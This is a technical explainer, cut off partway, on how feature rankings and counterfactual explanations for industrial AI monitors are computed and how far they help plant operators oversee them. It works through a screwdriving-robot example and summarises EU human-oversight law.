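# Counterfactual and feature-ranking explanations for operators of industrial AI systems and robots

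## What operators oversee and what an explanation must do for them

Factories and process plants use AI models to forecast faults, inspect parts and guide or stop robots. A person on shift usually remains responsible for the result and has to decide whether to act on the model's output. To help with this decision, engineers add information to the output, such as feature rankings and counterfactual explanations. A feature ranking lists the inputs that contributed most to the output. A counterfactual explanation describes how the inputs would have to differ for the model to give a different output. Both come from explainable AI (XAI), a field that develops methods to make AI models understandable to people.

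Researchers disagree about how much counterfactual and feature-ranking explanations help operators. Some think explanations let workers catch AI errors they would otherwise miss. Others think counterfactuals help more than feature rankings because they suggest something to change. Sceptics reply that explanations mainly make people follow the AI more often, whether it is right or wrong. Some who study robots think a worker beside a moving robot arm needs control and good timing more than explanations. The disagreement comes partly from differences in the work and partly from what experimenters chose to measure.

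An operator is the person who runs or supervises a machine, robot or process on shift, usually without training in machine learning. The European Union's 2023 Machinery Regulation also counts anyone who installs, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves a machine as an operator. Human oversight is a person's ability to understand a system's output, reject it, and intervene in the system or stop it.

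### Three situations

In a control room, the operator supervises a continuous process such as refining, papermaking or food production. The EXPLAIN Project's *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from a European research project that ran from 2022 to 2025, describes plants that run day and night, with sensors that record temperature, pressure and flow every few seconds or even milliseconds. An AI model uses these readings to forecast, for example, that a pump will fail. The operator sees the forecast on a screen, next to trend curves and alarms, and can change a setting, reduce throughput, send someone to look at the pump, or wait. How long they have to decide depends on how early the warning comes and how slowly the process responds. If the warning comes 40 minutes ahead and a change of feed takes 25 minutes to have an effect, they have 15 minutes. If the operator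 acts and the pump keeps running, it is hard to tell whether the action prevented a failure or the forecast was wrong.

On an inspection line, a camera photographs each part and a model passes or rejects it, sometimes adding a score or marking a region of the image. The inspector can look at the image or the part, confirm or reverse the verdict, or set the part aside for measurement. The pace of the line limits the time for each review. If a part arrives every ten seconds and the model rejects one in twenty, an inspector who reviews only the rejects has an average of 200 seconds for each, but will never catch a defective part that the model passed. Reviewing every part leaves ten seconds for each.

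In workshops, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often checked every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The sessions were exploratory and the participants were not factory inspectors, but inspectors on a production line face the same choice between checking everything badly and checking a selection.

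In human-robot collaboration, where a person and a robot share a task or a workspace, the operator faces two decisions with very different time limits. When the robot moves unexpectedly, the operator sees the movement and perhaps a warning light, and can step back or press the emergency stop. An arm travelling at half a metre per second covers one metre in two seconds, which is too little time to read a list of sensor readings. Once the robot has stopped, the pressure comes from lost production. The operator sees a message on a panel and can restart the robot, clear a jam or call a technician. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires that releasing an emergency stop only permits a restart and does not cause one. After other stops, it allows a machine in automatic mode to restart without a person, provided that no hazard results. When a person does decide whether to restart, they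 have time to use an explanation.

A robot or workstation may also change its behaviour without stopping. Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo (2026), in *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0*, describe a controller called CEPC that adjusts the workflow in real time, accepts a human override, and uses only the states of the machine and the workpiece. An explanation computed from such a controller could attribute a slower pace to a machine fault but not to the worker's fatigue, because the controller has no data on fatigue.

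### Two kinds of explanation

A feature is one input to a model, such as a sensor reading. A local explanation covers a single output, such as why the model rejected a particular casting. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over many inputs, for example that pores in the metal affect its decisions more than scratches do overall. An operator making a decision needs a local explanation first. Global explanations are more useful earlier, during operator training, when the operator learns where the model tends to fail.

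The EXPLAIN Project gives decision trees and linear regressions as examples of models simple enough for a person to read without a separate explanation. For more complex models, engineers use post-hoc explanations, which they compute with an additional method after the model is trained. Most feature rankings and counterfactuals for industrial models are post-hoc.

The additional method can fail independently of the model, giving a misleading explanation for a sound forecast or a plausible explanation for a bad one. The guidebook therefore recommends that developers evaluate the model and the explanation separately. It also reports that designers distinguish the two but operators often do not, so an operator who finds the explanation absurd may also reject a correct forecast.

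For the pump forecast, a feature ranking (also called feature importance or feature attribution) might put bearing temperature first, vibration second and flow third. For images, the ranking is usually shown as a heatmap, which colours the regions that most affected the output.

A counterfactual explanation of the same forecast might be that the model would not have predicted a failure if the bearing temperature had been 70 °C instead of 85 °C. This is a point counterfactual because it gives one alternative value per feature. An interval counterfactual gives a range, such as any temperature below 72 °C. A contrastive explanation answers "why this rather than that?" The person asking may name the alternative, for instance by asking why the model rejected a part rather than sending it to rework.

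Each of these explanations describes the model, so it doesn't show whether cooling the bearing would save the pump, which depends on the plant.

### Four outcomes that studies often merge

An explanation can change what a person knows, says and does, and how well they do it. Experimenters measure these effects in different ways, and a result for one does not carry over to the others.

Understanding of the model means knowing how inputs lead to outputs. An experimenter can test it by presenting a new case and asking the person to predict the model's output. Stated trust is the trust a person reports in a questionnaire. It can change for reasons unrelated to any explanation. The EXPLAIN Project found that trust also depends on whether workers have control over the AI and whether it is useful in their daily tasks over time. The aim is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the system's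 reliability, rather than a high average score.

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the AI's output. Over-reliance means following wrong outputs, and under-reliance means rejecting right ones. The outcome that matters for the plant is correct intervention, in which the operator overrules wrong outputs, leaves right ones alone, and chooses a suitable action when overruling. An operator may understand why a model gave a warning and still ignore a real fault because stopping the line needs a supervisor's permission. Another may report low trust but follow every recommendation because there is no time to check.

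In an example with invented numbers, a worker reviews 100 AI recommendations, of which 90 are right and 10 wrong, and overruling a wrong one always leads to the right decision. The worker first sees the recommendations without explanations, an experimental condition called AI-only support, and then reviews an equivalent set with explanations.

| | AI-only support | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
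| Right recommendations followed, of 90 | 88 | 90 |
| Wrong recommendations overruled, of 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Recommendations followed in all | 94 | 99 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 92 | 91 |

With the explanation, the worker catches one of the AI's ten errors instead of four, and catching errors was the reason for having a person there. Correct decisions fall from 92 to 91, a difference that a modest experiment would probably miss. Blindly following every recommendation would have produced 90. Reliance rises from 94 to 99, so an experimenter who counted only how often workers followed the AI could report that the explanation had succeeded.

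Whether the explanation helps also depends on the cost of each mistake. If a missed error costs ten times as much as a needless override, the worker's mistakes cost 62 units with AI-only support (six missed errors and two needless overrides) and 90 with the explanation. In a plant where needless stops cost more than missed errors, the same behaviour could be an improvement.

More reliance can also lead to better decisions. Suppose the worker had started out suspicious, following only 70 of the 90 right recommendations and overruling the same 4 wrong ones, for a total of 74 correct decisions. An explanation that brought this worker to the right-hand column of the table would raise the total to 91, even though the number of caught errors would fall just as before. Readers of a study on reliance therefore need to know how much participants relied on the system at the start, how often they followed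 right outputs, and how often they followed wrong ones.

Faas and colleagues consider oversight effective when the overseer detects wrong outputs and malfunctions and intervenes appropriately. They draw on Sterz and colleagues, who set out four conditions for effective oversight. The person must have the means to intervene, know enough to recognise a risk, be in control of themselves (not exhausted, for example), and be motivated to do the job properly. An explanation contributes mainly to the second condition. It cannot make up for a missing stop button, and an exhausted operator may not read it.

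### What European law asks of human oversight

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, makes human oversight a duty for the systems that it classes as high-risk. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page obliges providers to design such systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. It lists what the system must enable the overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

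- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state through a stop button or similar procedure.

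Article 14 requires neither a ranking nor a counterfactual. The closest it comes is in its point on interpretation, which mentions "the interpretation tools and methods available" as something to take into account. The Article's list covers understanding, reliance and intervention. It does not include stated trust, although commentators sometimes add it. For example, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes automation bias as overtrust in AI outputs, whereas the Article refers to relying on them. A company that took this description literally might check compliance with a questionnaire and never observe what its operators do.

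These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. A system on the market before the date that applies to it generally comes under these rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

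Besides changing the date, the Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation into Section B of Annex I of the AI Act. Only a handful of the Act's provisions apply to products in that section, and Article 14 is not one of them. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that these additions must reflect the part of the Act that contains Article 14 and must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a notice from a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, gives collision-avoidance devices and vision systems that detect people as examples of the AI affected. It cautions that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

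The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, so it may cover such systems for up to eighteen months without an equivalent of Article 14. During that period, a third party must still assess safety components that use machine learning and have self-evolving behaviour, according to the European Parliament's summary. The European Union also requires most machines to have an emergency stop that is available at all times and in every operating mode, and it tells manufacturers to avoid monitoring work that demands long periods of concentration.

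The same Regulation requires machines with self-evolving behaviour and some degree of autonomy, where relevant, to communicate their planned actions to operators comprehensibly, "such as what it is going to do and why". Because the requirement concerns planned actions, a feature ranking that appears after a robot has stopped may not satisfy it.

Many forecasting and inspection systems will stay outside these rules. Under the Omnibus, AI used only for non-safety aspects of quality control or performance optimisation is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A camera that checks casings for scratches seems to fall clearly outside. A model that forecasts pressure in a vessel of hazardous chemicals may well fall inside, and its provider would have to examine what happens when the forecast is wrong. For systems outside the rules, a company's reason to provide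 explanations is practical.

### A screwdriving robot as a worked example

A small invented model allows a reader to check explanations by hand. A robot drives screws into housings, and a monitor stops it when a score exceeds 1.5. The monitor computes the score from three features:

score = 0.5T + 0.3V + 0.2C + 0.4TV

T, V and C are the deviations of torque, vibration and temperature from normal, each on a scale where 0 is normal. The current reading is T = 2, V = 1 and C = 1. The four terms are 1.0, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.8, which add up to a score of 2.3, so the robot stops.

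The operator sees a stationary robot and a message that the score is 2.3, above the limit of 1.5. To decide whether to restart the robot, they need to know whether something is wrong with the screw, the tool or the sensors. If the vibration sensor has come loose and the true value of V is 0, the true score is 1.2 and the stop was a false alarm. The formula has no feature for a loose sensor, so the operator has to think of that possibility from their own knowledge of the machine.

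Real monitors are seldom this readable, which is why they need post-hoc explanations. Because this formula is visible, anyone can check an explanation against what the model computes. The last term, 0.4TV, makes the effect of torque depend on vibration. One more unit of torque deviation adds 0.5 to the score when vibration is normal and 0.9 at the current vibration. In the current reading, this joint term accounts for 0.8 of the 2.3 points, and whoever computes a feature ranking has to decide how to divide it between torque and vibration.

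## How feature rankings are computed and what they leave out

The most common rule for dividing the screwdriving robot's shared 0.8 points between torque and vibration is the Shapley value. A feature's Shapley value is the average amount it adds to the output, taken over all orders in which the features could be added. Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in game theory in 1953 as a way to share winnings among players who earn more together than apart.

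### The Shapley formula

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give the value of feature i as:

φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

Here n is the number of features and S is a group of features that leaves out i. The sum covers every such group, including the empty one. f(S) is the model's output when the features in S have their current values and all others are set to a baseline, a reference value that represents the feature being absent. The term in square brackets is the change in the output when feature i joins the group. The fraction in front of it is the share of all orderings of the n features in which exactly the members of S come before i. There are |S|! ways to arrange the features before i, (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those after it, and n! orderings in all.

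For the robot, zero is the obvious baseline because it means normal on every scale. Torque can join four groups:

| Features already added | Score without torque | Score with torque | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1/3 |
| Vibration | 0.3 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1/6 |
| Temperature | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1/6 |
| Vibration and temperature | 0.5 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1/3 |

Torque adds 1.0 in half the orders and 1.8 in the other half, so its Shapley value is 1.4. Vibration adds 0.3 when it comes before torque and 1.1 when it comes after, so its value is 0.7. Temperature always adds 0.2. The three values sum to 2.3, the score on the operator's panel.

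Torque and vibration each receive 0.4 of their joint 0.8 points. This equal split is a convention, and nothing in the screwdriver makes torque responsible for exactly half. Lundberg and Lee defend the convention by proving that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of one number per feature, only Shapley values meet three conditions: the numbers add up to the output, an absent feature gets zero, and if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every group of features, its number doesn't fall.

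### SHAP, LIME and permutation importance

The exact calculation is rarely possible for a plant model because the number of groups doubles with each added feature, and thirty features form more than a billion. A trained model also cannot usually run with a sensor missing. Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), replaces each absent reading with values from background data, such as a month of normal operation, and averages the resulting outputs. A common shortcut treats the sensors as independent, so the software may feed the model combinations of readings that the machine never produces, such as high torque with an idle motor. A version called Kernel SHAP runs only a sample of the groups and estimates the Shapley values with a weighted linear regression. Other versions save time by using the internal structure of a particular type of model.

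Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?*. LIME builds a simple model that imitates the complex one near a single case. It makes variants of the case by switching features off at random and runs the complex model on each. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to variants that resemble the original case, and ranks the features by their coefficients in this linear model.

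For the robot, switching a feature off can mean setting it to zero. If LIME tried all eight combinations and weighted them equally, the coefficients would be 1.4, 0.7 and 0.2, the same as the Shapley values. If each switched-off feature divided a combination's weight by four, the coefficients would be 1.64, 0.94 and 0.2, and would no longer add up to the score. Whoever configures LIME decides how fast the weight falls. Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME's usual weighting as a rule of thumb and derive the weighting used in Kernel SHAP, which recovers the Shapley values.

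Permutation importance is a global explanation. An engineer takes many records with known outcomes, shuffles the vibration readings among them, leaves the other readings unchanged and measures how much more often the model is wrong. This can show that the monitor depends on vibration in general, but not why the robot stopped at 10:14. Permutation importance also measures a feature's effect on the model's accuracy, whereas SHAP and LIME measure its effect on the model's output. If a model reacts strongly to a sensor that carries no useful information, the sensor can have large Shapley values and a permutation importance near zero.

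### Forecasts over time and images

For neural networks, engineers often also use occlusion and Integrated Gradients. Occlusion replaces a small patch of the input with a neutral value and records how much the output changes. Integrated Gradients moves all inputs gradually from a baseline to their current values and adds up the effect of each input along the way. For the robot, it also gives 1.4, 0.7 and 0.2. When the input is a series of sensor readings, either method produces a heatmap with one row per sensor and one column per time step.

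Some forecasting models use the Transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. A Transformer computes attention weights, which determine how much it draws on each moment in the series when it processes another. Developers sometimes present these weights as a measure of importance because the model already computes them.

In the preprint *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this practice on simulated data from aircraft engines. Their models used sensor readings from the previous 30 cycles to forecast how many more cycles an engine would run. Blanking out the 20 per cent of readings that each method ranked highest moved the forecast by about 35 cycles for Integrated Gradients and occlusion, and by about 13 for attention. The comparison is uneven because the attention weights came from a Transformer and the other rankings from a different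 kind of network. The attention weights also identified moments but not sensors, so an engineer could learn that cycle 28 mattered but not whether to check pressure or temperature. Some forecasting models also learn a weight for each sensor, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test these.

A photograph has too many pixels for a ranked list, so the software colours the image instead. LIME divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, greys out different combinations of them, and keeps the patches that contributed most to the model's output. Occlusion covers one area at a time, and Integrated Gradients scores individual pixels. Grad-CAM, which is common in visual inspection, uses a late layer of the network, where each value corresponds to a large area of the image, so the coloured regions have soft edges.

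A heatmap shows where in an image the model responded, but not why. Colour over the rim of a casting could mean that the model responded to a crack, a reflection or a drop of oil. Some decisions also depend on the whole image rather than any part of it. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as retro, which no selection of patches can explain. An inspection model that rejects parts because the lamp has dimmed would pose the same problem.

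### What a ranking is good for

A ranking lets people compare what the model used with what they know about the machine. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94 per cent of the test data correctly. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which appeared in the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. An inspection model can learn a similar shortcut from its training photographs, and a heatmap that colours the conveyor belt instead of the part would expose it.

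In a process plant, a feature ranking can narrow down where to look for the cause of a fault. *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2026) applied SHAP and Integrated Gradients to a network that classified faults in a simulated chemical plant. When the plant lost the supply of one reactant, the rankings pointed to that reactant's feed valve. When the reactor's cooling-water temperature fluctuated, both methods picked out the same three features: the reactor temperature, the temperature of the cooling water leaving the reactor and the cooling-water valve.

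In the cooling-water case, the plant's control system moves the valve to compensate for the disturbance, so the valve's position is a consequence of the fault. Integrated Gradients ranked the valve first, and SHAP ranked the reactor temperature first. A technician who assumed the top-ranked feature was the cause could dismantle a valve that was working properly. Gravanis and colleagues judged the rankings using their own knowledge of the process and did not show them to operators.

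Rankings can also help someone notice a faulty sensor. If the robot's vibration sensor has come loose, the operator sees vibration in second place with 0.7 points but feels nothing unusual when they put a hand on the housing. *MOXAI* (Heistracher, Wachsenegger and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of glass production in which Ameli and colleagues used explanation methods to find which sensors were behaving abnormally. But if the sensor is stuck at zero while the tool shakes, vibration gets a Shapley value of zero and nothing on the screen directs the operator to it.

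When the scores have signs, a ranking can show that a prediction was close. In simulated milling data, Heistracher and colleagues found a machine failure that the model had missed, though it had put the probability of failure at 47 per cent. Air temperature, torque and tool wear had raised the estimate, while rotational speed and process temperature had lowered it. An operator who saw this might check the machine even though the model predicted no failure. Heistracher and colleagues caution that such an analysis locates the model's approximate decision boundary, which may have little to do with the cause of the defect.

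### One reading, several rankings

The robot's formula lets us see how much a ranking depends on choices that rarely appear on the screen. The table shows four ways to score the same reading (T = 2, V = 1, C = 1).

| Method | Torque | Vibration | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, baseline of zero | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Shapley values, baseline of T = 2, V = 0, C = 1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
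| Fall in the score if the feature alone returns to zero | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| Rise in the score for one more unit of the feature | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.2 |

The baseline in the second row describes a robot that has been driving hard screws all morning. It is warm and its torque is high, but it does not vibrate, and its score is 1.2. Against this baseline, vibration accounts for the whole rise to 2.3, and torque falls from first place to a contribution of zero. Both sets of Shapley values are correct, but the baseline of zero compares the stopped robot with a normal one, while the other compares it with the same robot an hour earlier. An operator who sees only the bars cannot tell which comparison they show.

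Many operators would probably read the first row as if it were the third. They would subtract vibration's 0.7 points from 2.3 and get 1.6, which is still above the limit of 1.5. They would then conclude that the robot would have stopped even without the vibration. In fact, the score would have been 1.2, below the limit, because removing the vibration removes the whole joint term, and the Shapley value includes only half of it. So operators cannot tell from a ranking alone what change would alter the output. *GRANITE* (2026) attributes disagreement between methods mainly to how they treat such joint terms and correlated features.

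In the fourth row vibration overtakes torque, because one more unit of vibration would raise the score more. Kantz, Staudinger and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Process Modelling*, looked for this kind of effect in a simulated electric arc furnace. From the simulation they knew how a small change in an input such as oxygen or arc power would alter the carbon content of the steel. When the model was accurate, methods that average its response around a case came close to these true effects, but SHAP and LIME did not. Kantz and colleagues acknowledge that their metric favours methods designed to measure effects. The result is a reason not to choose a furnace setting from a SHAP ranking, but it does not show that SHAP divides the model's output among the inputs wrongly.

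### Correlated sensors and retrained models

Sensor readings in a plant often rise and fall together. Suppose the robot also measures motor current, and the current always deviates from normal by the same amount as torque. After retraining, the monitor might take half of its torque information from the current. Every score would stay the same, but torque, current and vibration would now tie for first place with 0.7 points each. If the monitor used only the current, torque would disappear from the ranking.

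*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) describes how this happens in gradient-boosted trees, in which each decision tree corrects the errors of the trees before it. If the first tree happens to use torque, it accounts for much of what the current could have explained, and importance accumulates on torque. Changing the random seed, the number that fixes the chance choices in training, can swap the two features' ranks while accuracy hardly changes.

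*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026), a preprint by independent researchers, reports unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets. It also offers a proof that, when features are correlated, a ranking cannot at once reflect a single model faithfully, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in a definite order. It recommends averaging SHAP values over at least 25 models and reporting ties. *First-Mover Bias* proposes the same averaging method, so the two works are best counted as one line of evidence. The 68 per cent figure concerns average importance across many records, and the explanation of a single stop may be more or less stable. An operator may find a tie between torque and motor current more useful than a single top-ranked feature, since both lead to the same spindle.

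Nguyen and colleagues trained the same network twice with different random seeds and compared the heatmaps for 40 engines. The rank correlation, which is 1 for an identical order and 0 for no relation, was 0.63 for Integrated Gradients and 0.56 for occlusion. When they kept the network the same and added a little noise to the sensor readings, the correlation was 0.98. A supplier who demonstrated only the noise test would mislead a plant about how much the heatmaps could change after the next model update.

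Replacing one type of model with another can also change the feature ranking. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that identical predictions from different models were attributed to different features in more than a third of 93,510 comparisons across 24 datasets. An operator could therefore see a new sensor at the top of the list for a familiar fault, even though neither the machine nor the forecast has changed.

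Different methods can also rank the same model's features differently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods by Krishna and colleagues in which the median rank correlation was below 0.5. It argues that many such disagreements are unsurprising, because methods with different baselines or ways of removing a feature compute different quantities, as in the rows for the robot. Before drawing conclusions from a disagreement, an engineer should check that both methods explain the same output and use the same baseline.

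In the chemical plant, Gravanis and colleagues found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients differed on four faults. When the composition of a feed stream varied, SHAP ranked compressor work and the temperature of the separator's cooling water highest, while Integrated Gradients favoured two readings from the reactor's cooling circuit. All four readings had moved away from normal. Gravanis and colleagues preferred SHAP's choice because its readings had moved further, but how far a reading moves describes the plant and does not establish whether the network used it.

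Some of the variation is due to chance, because Kernel SHAP and LIME both draw random samples, so running them twice on the same case gives slightly different scores. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measured this while testing the effect of cutting a numerical feature into bands. Banding noticeably changed that feature's SHAP score in most cases but barely changed the order of the features. With LIME, rerunning the method changed the order more than banding did. These results are mildly reassuring for a screen that lists only the top three sensors, but less so for one that displays exact values.

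### Data scientists and operators

Pereira and colleagues argue in their survey that data scientists can interpret the results of SHAP, LIME and attention, but that these results are "rarely actionable for factory floor operators". Their example is a system that Mohapatra and colleagues tested on manufacturing workers. SHAP identified the movement of a chest sensor and the maximum heart rate as the main predictors of fatigue, and a dashboard displayed a continuous fatigue score. Neither the worker nor the scheduler could tell from the dashboard what to change at the workstation. Pereira and colleagues would prefer an instruction, such as to lower the bench to reduce overhead reaching.

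Other writers on manufacturing share this view. *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (2026) says that the output of SHAP and LIME is designed for model developers and data scientists, and proposes a further step to turn that output into guidance. *Explainable AI in Manufacturing and Industrial Cyber–Physical Systems*, a survey, observes that most explanations in the field are feature rankings and that they seldom lead to recommendations. These judgements concern the form of the output. Pereira and colleagues support theirs with an earlier review and one system, and did not test how operators use rankings.

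Some rankings are more useful to engineers than to operators. In *Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability*, Campagna, Lagomarsino and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which of two robot movements a person would trust more while the robot helped to pour chemicals. They used SHAP to examine how much the prediction depended on signs such as reaction time and gaze. A designer can use this information to adjust the robot's speed or distance. It is less useful to the operator, who already knows which movement they prefer.

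The argument for giving operators rankings is that they help with diagnosis, which comes before any decision about what to change. An operator who learns that vibration contributed to the stop can inspect the sensor mounting, listen to the tool or compare the reading with one from a neighbouring station. An instruction to replace the screwdriver bit would be easier to follow, but it would be wrong if the sensor was loose, and it would not help the operator find the mistake. The simulated chemical plant provides some support for this argument, since rankings there often led to the right part of the process.

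To use a feature ranking during a shift, an operator needs time to investigate, access to the equipment and feature names that correspond to something in the plant. An operator who reads "Cooling-water valve, reactor 2" can send a technician to the right place, but may not know where to send one after reading "xmv 10", the engineers' label for the same feature in the simulated plant.

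## How counterfactuals are computed and when an operator can act on them

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would alter the model's output, which a feature ranking does not show. To find one, software tries alternative inputs, runs the model on them and keeps one that gives the desired output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) described the search from which many later methods start. The paper concerns people subject to automated decisions who want to know what would have led to a better result, such as a loan applicant who learns that a higher income would have helped and can try to earn more. When the suggested change is a lower vibration reading, an operator still has to work out what on the machine would lower it.

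### The nearest input with a different output

Wachter and colleagues look for the alternative input x′ that solves:

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the current input, f(x′) is the model's output for the alternative x′, and y′ is the desired output. The first term penalises alternatives whose output is far from y′. The second, d(x, x′), is the distance between the alternative and the current input. The weight λ balances the two terms. The software solves for x′, then raises λ and solves again until the output is close enough to y′. This search can settle on an alternative that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so Wachter and colleagues run it from several random starting points and keep the best result.

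For the distance, they suggest adding up the changes in all features, each divided by a measure of how much that feature normally varies:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the median distance of its recorded values from their median. Dividing by MADₖ makes a 5 °C change count for little if the temperature swings by 20 °C every day, and for a lot if it rarely changes. Summing absolute changes also tends to leave most features unchanged, whereas summing squared changes spreads small adjustments over many features.

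The choice of distance can determine whether a counterfactual is sensible or absurd. Wachter and colleagues explained a model that predicts law students' first-year grades. One student had a previous grade average of 2.7. With plain squared distances, the student would have needed 8.4 to get an average prediction. With the distance above, the counterfactual kept the grade average at 2.7 and raised the entrance exam score from 18.3 to 34.9.

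### One feature at a time

The screwdriving robot's score of 2.3 has to fall by 0.8 to reach the limit of 1.5. At the current reading, each unit of vibration contributes 1.1 points, so vibration has to fall by 0.8 / 1.1, or about 0.73. The same calculation for each feature, with the other two held at their current values, gives:

| Feature changed | Points per unit | Current value | Value needed | Size of change |
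|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration | 1.1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Torque | 0.9 | 2 | 1.11 | 0.89 |
| Temperature | 0.2 | 1 | −3 | 4 |

The smallest single change is to vibration, although torque has the higher Shapley value. Both results are correct. Shapley values divide the whole score among the features, whereas the counterfactual depends only on the 0.8 points by which the score must fall. Near the current reading, changing vibration lowers the score faster than changing torque does.

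The nearest counterfactual also depends on how the features are scaled and whether distances are squared. If vibration had a median absolute deviation of 0.5 and torque one of 1, the vibration change would count as 1.45 and the torque change as 0.89, so the torque counterfactual would be nearest. With squared distances on the original scale, the nearest counterfactual would be a torque of about 1.64, a vibration of 0.52 and a temperature of 0.90, which would give the operator three small changes to consider instead of one.

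Even with the original scale and absolute changes, a search could return the counterfactual that changes torque. From there, shifting a little of the required change from torque to vibration increases the total change, which falls only after a larger shift. The search may therefore stop at the torque counterfactual and miss the better solution.

### Sparsity, plausibility, diversity and fixed features

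The nearest alternative may be useless to the operator, so researchers have added requirements such as sparsity, which means changing few features, and plausibility, which means that the alternative resembles data that could really occur. A torque of 2 with a vibration of 0.27 is plausible for the robot if it has driven hard screws smoothly before. A temperature deviation of −3 may be implausible if the plant has never recorded one that low.

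Plausibility is a particular problem for images. Wachter and colleagues point out that searching for a counterfactual is essentially the same as searching for an adversarial perturbation, a tiny change to an image that makes a model misclassify it. For an inspection camera, the nearest "good" version of a rejected casting could be the same photograph with invisible changes to thousands of pixels. The inspector would see two images that look identical and learn nothing about the defect.

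Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiCE, a widely used method that produces several counterfactuals at once. For k counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ, it minimises:

(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

The first term penalises counterfactuals that do not give the desired output y. It falls to zero once the output is on the right side of the threshold by a set margin, so it does not push the search towards larger changes than necessary. The second term keeps the counterfactuals close to the current input x. The last term uses det(K), the determinant of a matrix K, to reward differences between the counterfactuals. K has one row and one column per counterfactual, and each entry is 1 / (1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ)).

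For two counterfactuals a distance d apart, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + d)². If DiCE proposed vibrations of 0.27 and 0.20 for the robot, they would be 0.07 apart and the determinant would be 0.13. If it proposed one change to vibration and one to torque, they would be 1.62 apart and the determinant would be 0.85. The operator would then have two different variables to investigate.

After the search, DiCE makes each counterfactual sparser by restoring features that changed only slightly to their original values, one by one, as long as the output stays as desired. Users can also set a permitted range for each feature or list the features that may change. In a plant, an engineer could exclude the outdoor temperature, the age of a pump and any setting that the operator has no authority to change.

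Excluding a feature from the search prevents counterfactuals from revealing that the model depends on it. Mothilal and colleagues found counterfactuals in which a defendant would have received bail if he had been white. The defendant can't change his race, but the counterfactual exposes a possible bias in the model. Engineers checking an industrial model should therefore run the search without exclusions, even if the search for operators excludes some features.

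Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on data about income, loans, credit risk and bail. Nearly all its counterfactuals gave the desired output, even with ten requested per case, and they were more varied than those from other methods. They were also further from the original input, because there is a trade-off between variety and closeness. The tests involved no human users.

### Changing an input and changing the machine

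Anyone can verify a counterfactual by entering the altered values and running the model. This is an advantage over LIME, which describes a simplified approximation of the model. But the check shows only how the model's output changes, not what would happen if someone made the change in reality. *Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) emphasises that DiCE and similar methods work with a model trained on data. In Mothilal and colleagues' income data, one counterfactual included getting married, probably because married people in the data earned more.

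Sensor readings in a plant share causes in the same way. Suppose the operator slows the robot's spindle until vibration falls to 0.27, and the slower spindle pushes the torque deviation up to 2.5. The score is now 1.8, and the robot stops again. The counterfactual was correct only if the torque deviation stayed at 2.

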